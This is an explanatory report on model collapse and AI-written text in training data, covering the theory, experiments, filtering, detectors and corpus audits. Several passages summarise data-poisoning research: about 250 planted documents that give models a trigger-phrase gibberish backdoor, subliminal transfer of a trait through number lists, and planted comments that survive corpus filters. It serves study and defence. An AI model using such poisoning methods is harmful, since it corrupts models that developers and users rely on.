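The left side has an expected value of σ². The last term has an expected value of σ²/n, because that is the variance of an average of n numbers. The remaining term is the fitted variance, so its expected value is:

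σ² − σ²/n = σ²(1 − 1/n)

Each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n, so after k rounds it is σ²(1 − 1/n)^k. With 100 letters and 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n when they compute the variance. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero. With the correction, each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. If one round multiplies it by 1.5 and the next by 0.5, the factors average 1, but only 75% of the variance is left. With 100 letters, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds, while a few runs in which the variance grew keep the average at 100%. Without the correction, the bias shrinks the variance further, and a typical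 run has about 13% left.

Words disappear in a similar way. If a word happens to be missing from one round's sample, a model that copies the sample's word frequencies gives it a probability of zero, so the word can't reappear in later rounds. The table applies a formula from Suresh and colleagues to ten rounds of copying.

| Times the word appeared in the original text | Chance that it survives ten rounds |
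|---|---|
| 1 | At least 16% |
| 10 | At least 82% |
| 100 | Almost 100% |

When models are trained on earlier models' text, rare wording can disappear much sooner than common words. If only one resident mentioned a lane that floods, the lane would probably vanish from later models' text, while "traffic" would remain. Total collapse is slow when samples are large. A bell curve refitted each round to n samples from the previous curve takes roughly n rounds to collapse, and *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) calculates that the expected time until only one outcome is left grows in proportion to the size of each sample. Taken at face value, this means that total collapse poses virtually no present threat, so the loss of rare wording is the more realistic concern.

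### The experiment behind the alarm

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) popularized the term "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, when a model loses rare content, from late collapse, when its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They first fine-tuned the pretrained model (trained it further) on the real text. They then cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the 64 tokens after each block, and fine-tuned a new copy of the pretrained model on the result. Each later generation was trained on the output of the one before.

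The paper measures performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on real text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on no original text, the paper describes the loss in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or by 20 to 28 points, but on either reading the models were still much better at the task than before fine-tuning. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the loss was minor.

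In one sample, the ninth-generation model was given a passage about medieval church towers and produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues tried to rule out repetition as the cause by penalising repeated phrases, but this doubled perplexity from the original experiment.

The experiment shows that collapse can happen in a language model, but its conditions were much harsher than those of ordinary training. The worse result occurred only when the researchers discarded all the original text. They also generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing each token at random, and so removes unusual wording before the next model starts training. The test was milder in one respect, because every generation restarted from a model already trained on a large amount of other text.

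### Keeping the old data

Developers don't have to throw away old text when they collect new text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each round with adding to it. Linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, shows the difference clearly. If each round produces the same amount of new data, the error of the nth model, relative to the first, is:

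- n if new data replaces old data
- 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² if new data joins the old data

| Generation | Error when replacing data | Error when adding data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because each later batch makes up a smaller share of the accumulated data. The tenth batch, for example, is only a tenth of the data, so its random errors move the fitted line a tenth as far. The error depends on the square of that shift, so the batch's effect on it is a hundredth as large.

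Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. When each new model trained only on stories generated by the previous one, the models got steadily worse. When the researchers kept all the earlier stories and added the new ones, later models were as good as the first or better. Models also got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old stories with a larger number of new ones, so a larger dataset alone doesn't explain the benefit of keeping the old stories.

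With images of faces, however, error still rose slowly when the old images stayed in the data, and details such as glasses disappeared from the output. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original children's stories, so the language experiment shows that models can preserve the quality of a starting dataset, but not that they preserve the full variety of human writing.

What developers do is closer to adding new data to old data than to replacing the old data, since they can keep using web snapshots from before ChatGPT. But those snapshots contain no human writing about a 2026 planning application, and no slang that people invented last year. For new subjects, the share of model text among recent pages matters more than the share in the whole archive.

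### Why a small share could still do harm

A limit on error over many rounds isn't enough for a developer who wants the next model to be better. Developers buy more data because error usually falls in a predictable way as the dataset grows, a pattern called a scaling law. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, found that a fixed share of synthetic data can stop that improvement. For linear regression with a large dataset, their result is approximately:

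error = σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of quantities to estimate, σ² is the noise in the data, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the relationship in the synthetic data is from the true one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. The table uses a more exact version of the formula, with d = 100, σ² = 1 and c² = 1.

| Training examples | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
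|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.131 |
| 10,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0103 | 0.0210 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |

With 10% synthetic data, increasing the training set from 1 million examples to 100 million brings almost no improvement. With 1%, the limit is a hundred times lower, and someone with 10,000 examples would hardly notice the contamination. The paper's claim that even 1% causes collapse therefore doesn't imply that a model trained on such data would be useless.

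The example also assumes bad data, since Dohmatob and colleagues describe c² = 1 as very low quality. They count any data that differs from the real distribution as synthetic, so in their formula a human-written website that is consistently wrong would do the same damage, and model text that matches the real data perfectly would do none. Consistent errors are harmful because more data of the same kind doesn't correct them. If chatbots add flood risk to letters from people who never worried about it, a model trained on those letters will overestimate how much residents worry about flooding, even if it is trained on a million more of them.

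This is also the main reason the two theories disagree. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that a model's errors are random and get smaller as it gets more training data. Dohmatob and colleagues keep the quality of the synthetic data fixed however large the dataset becomes. Chatbots probably produce both kinds of error. Some of their mistakes vary from answer to answer, but preference training gives them lasting habits that more data won't average out.

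The evidence from language models is weaker than the theory. Dohmatob and colleagues mixed children's stories written by a small GPT-2 model into the stories it had been trained on. Moderate amounts of the model's text slowed the improvement from extra data. The researchers expected the improvement to level off eventually, but they did not observe this. In a separate test using only synthetic stories, larger models did better than smaller ones until the dataset became very large, and then did worse. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues had earlier predicted several other kinds of decay in *A Tale of Tails* (2024), including the loss of skills a model had already learned.

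### Which case real pretraining resembles

The most useful evidence about pretraining comes from a much larger experiment in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025). It covered more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on as many as 200 billion tokens. The training data combined ordinary web text with text from a Mistral model. The model either rephrased existing web pages, as clear prose or as questions and answers, or wrote new textbook chapters from outlines or keywords.

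| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One third rephrased pages, two thirds web text | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large datasets |
| Textbook chapters only | Notably worse |
| One third textbook chapters, two thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbook chapters, one third web text | Worse |

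Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. These results show that model text doesn't always spoil a corpus, and that its effect depends on the kind and amount. A high share of synthetic text did more harm with larger models than with larger datasets.

Rephrased pages resemble model-assisted text, because only the wording comes from a model. The textbook chapters are closer to relayed text that a model wrote from a one-line request. If the comparison holds, a letter that a resident drafted and ChatGPT polished is safer training data than a letter ChatGPT wrote from scratch. The comparison is rough, because Kang and colleagues designed their prompts to produce useful training text, while someone who posts on LinkedIn has other aims.

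The study covers only one round of training on synthetic text, so it can't show whether small losses would build up over several generations. Its main measure was an average over 15 collections of English text, so a model could score well and still lose the vocabulary of a small town or a little-known hobby.

In practice, models also learn from other companies' models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies simplified networks of models that train on one another's output. A model's collapse depends on whether data from an unstable source can reach it, directly or through other models. A model that learns only from synthetic text can remain stable if the model that wrote the text had a stable source. On the web, relayed text connects many companies' models, but developers also keep a large stock of older human writing.

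Researchers disagree partly about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list four meanings in the research literature, including error that grows without limit and output that narrows to a few types. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also notes that the field has no general definition. A developer who keeps old data can reasonably expect to avoid runaway error, but the next model may still write with less variety.

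These results suggest that current pretraining is far from the worst case in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment. Developers can keep old text, and model text is still a minority of the web, at about 24% of pages by Visokay and colleagues' estimate. Later models seem more likely to develop a lasting bias towards patterns common in model text than to produce gibberish.

### When people choose what to post

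Most of these experiments train on everything a model writes, but relayed text has been chosen by a person, who may have rejected other answers or edited this one before posting it. *Escaping Collapse* (2025) argues that avoiding collapse requires some signal from outside the model, and that people can provide it by picking good answers or rewriting poor ones. If residents throw away letters that contain mistakes, the letters posted online will be more accurate than the chatbot's average output.

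But selection also favours whatever people happen to like. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied this using the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. A user picks one to enlarge, and a public dataset collected the enlarged pictures. If users choose from a large number of options, the probability of each kind of output changes as follows:

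new probability = old probability × e^r ÷ average of e^r

Here r measures how much people like that kind of output. Training on the selected outputs therefore has the same effect as preference training, although nobody intends it and the developer never sees the rejected outputs. If the process repeats with no other data, only the best-liked outputs remain.

An invented example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's objection letters call a development "overbearing", and people's choices double the odds of the word in each round. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 32 to 9 after five rounds, so the word then appears in 32 of every 41 letters, or 78%.

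Now suppose that people write half of each round's letters without a model, and that 10% of those letters always contain the word. If p is the share of the last model's letters with the word, doubling the odds turns it into 2p/(1 + p), and the next model learns from a mixture:

next share = ½ × 10% + ½ × 2p/(1 + p)

This settles at 25%, because putting p = 25% into the formula gives 5% + 20%. The human letters prevent collapse, but they don't bring the word back to 10%.

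The human half is a fixed anchor only if people's vocabulary stays the same. Suppose instead that in each round, the share in human letters moves a tenth of the way towards the latest model's share.

| Round | Selected model letters only | Half human, fixed at 10% | Half human, drifting | Share in the drifting human letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 78% | 23% | 25% | 13% |
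| 10 | 99% | 25% | 35% | 20% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 25% | 51% | 35% |

For the first five rounds, the drift makes hardly any difference. After 20 rounds, the word is twice as common as it would have been without drift, and its use eventually reaches 100%. A slower drift only delays this, because nothing in the example returns people to their old habits.

Real people probably do have such a pull toward their old habits. If their use stays at four fifths of their old habit plus one fifth of the model's, the word settles at about 30% in the mixture and 14% in human letters. Selection can also work against a word. If people recognize "delve" as a sign of AI and delete it often enough to halve its odds each round, it settles at about 7% in the version where half the text is fixed human writing. The outcome depends on whether people keep copying a habit, and the evidence on uptake is not yet enough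 to tell.

If selected model text makes up 24% of each round's letters instead of half, and human use of "overbearing" stays fixed, the word settles at only 13%. All these figures assume that a model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data. In practice, developers add their own preference training afterwards, which can strengthen or remove a habit.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the effect of selection on small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as planes and cats. When they selected pictures that a classifier rated as likely to be planes, planes came to dominate. When they instead selected pictures that the classifier was confident about, some kinds of object still became much more common than others, although the researchers weren't selecting for any particular kind. Similarly, people who choose the most professional-sounding letter could unintentionally change which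 topics appear in letters.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences change along with the model, using simulated users who come to prefer what the model shows them. When the users initially preferred planes, planes rose from about 10% of the pictures to over 95% in 20 rounds, while an initial preference for cats made cats dominate instead. When 90% of each training set was real pictures, all ten kinds stayed about equally common. With 50% real pictures and an initial preference for planes, the model kept its variety, but the four kinds that the researchers tracked each fell to between 6% and 8%.

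Wei and colleagues also prove that enough real data leads to a single stable result, whatever people preferred at first. The proof requires a much larger share of real data than the experiment did. At the strength of selection they used, it guarantees stability only if selected model output makes up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data. The real pictures in the study also never change, so it doesn't cover the case in which human writing drifts towards the model's.

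### Other traits that models can inherit

A later model can also pick up specific facts or behaviour from model text, even if its writing is as varied as before. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek-V3 often called itself ChatGPT. People had posted many ChatGPT conversations by then, so a model trained on the web could easily learn that an AI assistant is usually called ChatGPT. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) found this kind of confusion in 7 of 27 models. A wrong name is weak evidence that a model learned it from posted conversations, because the developer may have deliberately trained the model on ChatGPT's answers. Developers can also easily train a model to give its own name, so a correct name doesn't show that the training data was free of other models' text.

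Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass on a preference through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers, and its rate of naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to over 60%. The numbers don't refer to owls, so a person checking the data would see no reason to remove them.

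The effect generally appeared only when both models came from the same base model. Because the copy starts with the same parameters as the owl-loving model, an adjustment that makes it imitate that model's numbers also makes it more like that model in other ways. Text from ChatGPT on the web is therefore unlikely to pass on hidden traits to Claude by this route. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes one version of a model on another version's output. Any model can learn visible habits, such as a favourite phrase, from the words themselves, even without a shared base model.

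A small number of planted documents can sometimes change how a model behaves. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added documents to pretraining data to teach models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 documents worked for every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the number of documents mattered more than their share of the data.

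This result doesn't mean that 250 LinkedIn posts can change how a model writes. The experiment used a phrase that ordinary text didn't contain, so no other documents taught the model a different response to it. A common word such as "significant" appears in a huge number of human texts, which would outweigh a few hundred posts. The Reddit personas that Lopez described are closer to the experiment, since their followers post manifestos for future models to learn from and often use unusual names and terms. Such posts might teach a model what a persona is like without making it adopt the persona in ordinary conversations.

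The planted text also has to get into the training data. Some website owners serve endless nonsense to AI companies' crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched for such pages in more than 443 million documents from FineWeb, a public training dataset. The documents came from two web crawls in which Common Crawl had captured 36 pages from one nonsense site. One of those pages was in FineWeb, whose language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. Nonsense can therefore get into training data, but one page is far fewer than the planting experiment used, and the study didn't test the page's effect on a model.

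What people write about AI may also affect how later models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about AI that behaves badly made the models choose bad behaviour more often in tests. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced how often they did so from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but didn't remove them.

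This is good evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers controlled the training data. But they wrote documents specifically for the experiment and added them in large amounts, so it can't show how much ordinary posts about AI matter. It does suggest that a corpus could influence a model through its subject matter as well as its style. A story about a dangerous AI could have this effect whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

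### Whether a released model has become worse

The published evidence doesn't show that accidental web contamination has made any released model worse. Kang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was little large-scale evidence from practical pretraining, especially where much of the data was still natural. Their own experiments used synthetic text they made on purpose.

Some apparent effects of model text on later models have other explanations. Commentators called ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins a symptom of model collapse, but OpenAI traced the habit to a reward it used in training. DeepSeek-V3's confusion about its name may come from web text, but it isn't evidence that the model was less capable. Similar phrasing in different companies' models could come from shared human sources, similar preference training or text from other models.

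Models have also become much more capable since 2022, even as the share of model text on the web has risen. Severe damage is therefore unlikely, but better methods and more computing power over the same years could have masked a smaller loss. For example, a model can improve at mathematics while losing knowledge of how people in one town describe their streets.

A developer could measure the effect by training the same model twice, once on recent web pages as they are and once with likely model text replaced by human writing of the same length, date and subject. Both versions would need the same later training. The developer would then test them on standard benchmarks and on rare facts, unusual styles and less common languages because, in theory, performance on rare material would decline first. Doing this for a leading model would be very expensive, but a series of smaller models could show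 whether the difference grows with size.

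## Choosing and cleaning text for a training corpus

A developer collecting text for the next model has to decide what to do about pages that a chatbot may have written. The simplest choice is to use only text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Several other methods allow newer text, but they all let some model text through or discard some human writing.

### Stopping at 2022

A date cut-off is easy to apply, and it is very reliable if an archive captured the text before the cut-off. A date printed on the page is weaker evidence, because a site's owner can replace the text and leave the old date. With a cut-off, however, the model learns nothing from the past four years of writing.

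In 2024, Robyn Speer stopped updating wordfreq, a database of how often people use words in over 40 languages, partly because of model-written text. Speer wrote in *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans." X and Reddit had also stopped offering free data, and Speer no longer wanted to do work that could benefit generative AI.

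wordfreq had some protection against a bad source. For each word, it dropped the sources with the highest and lowest frequencies and averaged the rest. Suppose "delve" appears 5 times per million words in all seven English sources, and chatbots then raise it to 50 in the web source. The method drops the 50, and the average stays at 5. If Reddit and Twitter also rise to 50, only one of the three high figures gets dropped, and the average jumps to 23.

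The data in Speer's *wordfreq* still stops at about 2021, but people continue to use it. A software index that hosts its page counted about 408,000 downloads in one month, and code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage* counted about 39,000 in another. Many of these were probably automated installations, so neither figure shows how many people use it. Although the data is a poor guide to how people write now, it is a good baseline for measuring what has changed since it was collected.

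Archives of older text have become useful because they contain little model text. Lab News' *Lab Babble* column compares them to steel made before 1945, which scientists recovered from sunken ships to build radiation detectors because later steel was slightly radioactive. The comparison is imperfect, since modern steelmaking produces clean metal again, while new web pages still contain a lot of model text. The column also notes that the Internet Archive has passed a trillion pages, but some of these are from after 2022, so a developer who wants human writing has to select by capture date.

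### Preferring some kinds of site

Model text is less common on .edu, .gov and well-connected sites than on the rest of the web. About 12% of pages on the best-connected sites contain model text, but those sites held only 2.7% of the pages that Visokay and colleagues studied. A developer who used only those sites would halve the share of model text but lose 97% of the pages, including almost everything from small businesses, local groups and personal sites. Models tend to lose rare wording first, and much of it is probably on the excluded sites.

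A developer can instead look for individual sites that are mostly model-written. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, ran the Binoculars detector on 15 pages from each site and trained a classifier on the spread of scores. Combining pages helps because a detector that is wrong about one page is usually right about most of the others. The choice of pages also mattered a great deal:

| Pages used | Human sites wrongly flagged | Model-written sites missed |
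|---|---|---|
| Any page in English | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| Only pages with at least 200 tokens | 0.82% | 6.0% |
| Also excluding pages that aren't ordinary prose | 0.22% | 1.4% |
| Also excluding pages that mostly repeat others on the site | 0.12% | 1.5% |

By this method, 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 were mostly model-written. But only about 117,000 of the 1.3 million sites sampled had the 15 suitable pages the method requires, so the other 91% couldn't be classified. One of the human-written sites it wrongly flagged hosts the Bible, which models have largely memorized. The free detector also misses text from the newest models. According to He and Govindan, a commercial detector would catch that text but cost more than 300 times as much.

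### Running a detector over everything

A detector can also judge each document separately. In an invented example, a corpus has a million documents, 24% of them model text, and the developer removes every document the detector flags. The detector has a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 2%.

| | Before filtering | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model text | 240,000 | 204,000 | 36,000 |
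| Human text | 760,000 | 15,200 | 744,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 219,200 | 780,800 |
| Share of model text | 24% | 93% | 4.6% |

In general, if p is the share of model text before filtering:

share left = p × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × (1 − false positive rate)]

Cutting model text from 24% to 4.6% seems worth losing 2% of the human text. Results on real web pages could be worse. With the open Pangram model's 72.5% sensitivity and 4.5% false positive rate on English pages, the developer would lose 4.5% of the human text, and 8.3% of the remaining text would be model text.

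The 2% is also an average, and the rate may be far higher for people who write predictable text, such as formal letters or simple second-language English. Suppose these writers produced 38,000 of the 760,000 human documents, and the detector wrongly flags 12% of theirs and 1.5% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still about 2%, but their documents are removed at eight times the rate of other people's, so the next model learns less from their writing.

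The best detectors now rarely flag second-language English as AI-written, though machine-translated text is still a problem. The choice of detector also affects which sites lose the most human-written pages. The open Pangram model wrongly flagged fewer of these pages than Binoculars on .gov and .edu sites, but more on .com sites. A developer should therefore measure the false positive rate separately for each kind of source and writer, and could use a higher cut-off where that rate is too high.

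### Removing near-duplicates

Developers routinely remove copies and near-copies from training data. A program typically cuts documents into short chunks, computes a hash of each chunk, and discards documents that share too many hashes with others. This removes mass-produced pages that reuse a template, and it stops a model from memorizing text that would otherwise appear thousands of times. It also removes human text that people repeat for good reasons, such as form letters.

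Removing duplicates does little against text from chatbots, because a model can word every copy differently. If 5,000 people each ask a chatbot for a letter about traffic, the letters may make the same three points without sharing many exact phrases. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether planted comments on web pages would get past the filters of Dolma 3, an open training corpus, and found that removing duplicates made no difference to how many survived.

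The other filters in that test removed far more. About 29% of the pages with comments passed rules about format and repetition, 40% of those passed a check for English, and 47% of those passed a quality filter, which left 5.5% of the original pages. But none of these filters checks who wrote the text. They discard human pages for the same reasons, and a chatbot's tidy English should usually pass. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reproduced FineWeb's filters and found that they kept even some nonsense, passing 3% of the archived pages of it meant to trap AI companies' crawlers.

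### Why relayed text on trusted sites remains

Relayed text on a well-regarded site can pass every step so far. Suppose a respected gardening forum has a page with 20 comments, two of which members pasted from ChatGPT. A developer who prefers trusted sources keeps the forum, and so does a site-level filter, since people wrote most of the forum's text. Deduplication doesn't remove the two comments because they aren't copies of anything. Each may be too short for a detector to judge alone, and a detector that scores the whole page may miss them because most of the page is human writing. If it does flag the page, removing the page also discards the 18 comments that people wrote.

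People also edit what they post, and moderators delete the most obvious model-written posts. Detectors most often miss edited text, short text and text that imitates a particular style, so these would make up a larger share of the 36,000 model-written documents left in the example than of the original 240,000. The remaining text may do less harm than obvious chatbot prose, but the developer can't assume that it has none of the model's habits or mistakes.

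### Keeping suspected model text with a label

Instead of deleting a suspicious document, a developer can label it with its detector score and train on it less often. This avoids losing a human document entirely because of one mistake. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, did this by giving each document a weight:

weight ∝ (1 − q)^b

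Here q is the detector's estimate of the probability that a model wrote the document, and b controls how strongly q affects selection. If b is 1, a document with a q of 0.1 is nine times as likely to be picked as one with a q of 0.9. If b is 2, it is 81 times as likely.

They fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million), on Wikipedia text for ten generations. From the second generation on, half of the available text was human and half came from the previous generation's model. Weighting reduced the last generation's perplexity by 26% in one of four setups and by 1% to 5% in the others, compared with training on all the text. It also did better than a perfect filter that removed all the model text.

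That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the weighted models trained on three times as many examples, which could explain some or all of their advantage. The weighted method drew 1.5 times as many documents as the whole pool contained, with repeats, while the perfect filter left only the human-written half. Drayson and colleagues also didn't test pretraining from scratch. Still, the experiment is good evidence that an imperfect detector can be useful without being used to delete anything.

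A developer could also put a visible tag at the start of each suspected document. A model might then learn to associate chatbot habits with the tag, and the developer could leave the tag out when using the model. The drawback of either kind of label is that the AI-written text stays in the corpus, and any that the detector misses is treated as human-written.

### Paying for human writing

Paying people to write new text is expensive at the scale of pretraining. At an assumed 10 cents a word, a billion tokens (roughly 750 million words) would cost $75 million. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens, so replacing it would cost over $1 trillion. Paying writers makes sense for small collections that are hard to find elsewhere, such as recent writing in a less common language.

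Buying existing text is cheaper per word, but still too expensive for most buyers. Speer complained that Reddit sells its archives "at a price that only OpenAI will pay". Paying for text also doesn't prove that a person wrote it, since Reddit users and paid crowd workers sometimes paste in a chatbot's text. Buyers should therefore use the contract to ask for evidence of human authorship, such as a capture date before ChatGPT's release or a record of how the author wrote the text.

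### Filtered, unfiltered and synthetic data compared

Cleaner data doesn't always produce a better model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared an unfiltered pool of Common Crawl text with several filtered versions. The filtered versions were better for small models or short training runs. With enough training, a model with 1 billion parameters did best on the unfiltered pool, reaching a loss of 3.37. This is probably because a larger model can learn from the useful pages without being harmed much by the junk, while a strict filter leaves it with less to learn.

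However, the pool dates from before 2023, so its junk was mostly menus, spam and repetition. The result is a reason not to discard too much human text, but it doesn't show that chatbot text is harmless.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested synthetic training text, which a small model, Gemma 3 1B, wrote by turning web pages into tutorials or maths problems. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each, and averaged their scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics.

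| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| DCLM, a well-filtered web corpus | 13.77 |
| FineWeb pages rated high for educational value | 11.82 |
| FineWeb pages rated low | 8.83 |
| Tutorials based on high-rated pages, alone | 12.32 |
| Half such tutorials, half high-rated pages | 14.30 |
| Half maths problems, half high-rated pages | 15.31 |
| Half tutorials based on low-rated pages, half high-rated pages | 12.99 |

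Mixing synthetic and original text worked better than using either alone. Even tutorials based on low-rated pages helped when the other half of the data was good. Repeated runs with different random starting points varied by at most about half a point, so the larger differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage of mixing in maths problems also held in models of up to 6.2 billion parameters.

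Some of the gain probably comes from practising the format of the tests, as Niklaus and colleagues warn. Turning pages into tables with questions raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points, but lowered the score on a test of everyday common sense from 9.25 to 7.66. Original web text helped restore that ability.

The more varied text made better training data, even though it followed instructions less reliably. When the researchers asked two models for maths problems, Qwen 3 followed the instructions every time, while SmolLM2 gave a complete solution in only 68% of a sample. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher. In samples of 1,000, 115 of Qwen 3's texts opened with identical wording, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. SmolLM2's training in rewriting text may also have helped, but the result fits the concern that repetition in chatbots' text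 makes it less useful for training.

The best proportion of synthetic text is uncertain. Kang and colleagues found that about 30% worked best for rephrased pages, while Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores at 60% to 80%. The studies used different web text and different measures. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts varied English text, which depends on broad coverage of the language. Niklaus and colleagues used test scores, which depend on knowledge and practice with questions.

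### Why contamination is different

These results may not apply to the model text already on the web, because a developer who makes synthetic data knows which documents are synthetic and can change their share, check them for errors, or remove them if a small trial model gets worse. In both studies, most of the useful synthetic text also started from a different human-written page each time, so people supplied the variety. But someone who asks a chatbot for a LinkedIn post often supplies only one line, and the model fills in the rest from its usual patterns.

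Unlabelled model text also makes it hard to control the mixture of human and synthetic text. Suppose a developer wants 30% synthetic text and takes the other 70% from a web corpus that is 24% model text. The actual synthetic share is 30% + 0.7 × 24%, or about 47%. The developer wouldn't know which models wrote the extra text, or how much of it repeats an earlier model's mistakes.

Adding good text can matter more than removing bad text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding text about well-behaved AI did the most to improve the models' behaviour, and also filtering out other text about AI added little benefit. But the filter targeted text about AI, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of removing text written by AI.

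### What developers disclose

Developers report a good deal about the synthetic data they add deliberately. Niklaus and colleagues cite reports on several models pretrained with hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens, including Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and NVIDIA's models. Kang and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, describe Meta's 2025 account of a separate training stage with synthetic reasoning data. They also report that Microsoft credits textbook-style text with improving reasoning but acknowledges that it may lead models to invent more facts.

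Companies that sell or promote synthetic data have an interest in reporting good results. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) presents its synthetic data as a way to overcome the diminishing returns of ordinary web text. Niklaus and colleagues tried two of its prompts, one that continues a page and one that summarizes it. Neither beat DCLM, but the test didn't cover DatologyAI's full method.

Open projects publish the most detail about filtering. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains that Hugging Face released the filtering code for FineWeb and the models from its tests. Hugging Face also published the prompts and text for its newer synthetic dataset. The three main filters described for Dolma 3 cover format, language and quality. A list like that isn't evidence that a developer removed AI-written text. Even a company's statement that it filters AI text means little without the detector's name,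 its cut-off and its error rates on similar documents.

### Checking a corpus

A buyer or auditor can start by tracing a random sample of documents to their sources. *Anti-AI in the Wild* traced a nonsense page in FineWeb to a Common Crawl capture whose timestamp matched to the second. The same check can show when an archive captured a document and whether the seller's date is right. If the seller can't provide a source and a capture date, the buyer can judge the text only by its style.

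If the seller filtered the corpus with a detector, an auditor who runs the same detector on the sample at the same cut-off will find no model text, even if the true share is 4.6%, because every remaining document has already passed. A different detector is better, as long as the auditor measures its false positives on old documents from the same sources. A watermark check, where a provider allows one, doesn't depend on style, but it can miss edited text.

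Searching for known phrases takes little effort and needs no detector. *Gaperon* (2025) describes searching an index of a training corpus for questions from a standard test, and reports that some quality filters increased the share of leaked questions, which could make a corpus look better than it is. An auditor could search a similar index for phrases that chatbots address to their users. Finding many would show that the cleaning was careless. These phrases are the easiest to remove, however, so their absence would prove little.

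The most direct test is to run documents of known origin through the seller's filters. If 980 of 1,000 human documents and 150 of 1,000 model documents pass, the filters have the error rates in the worked example. The human documents should include formal letters, second-language writing and machine translations, with enough of each to count the results separately. The model documents should include some that people edited before posting, since those are the most likely to pass.
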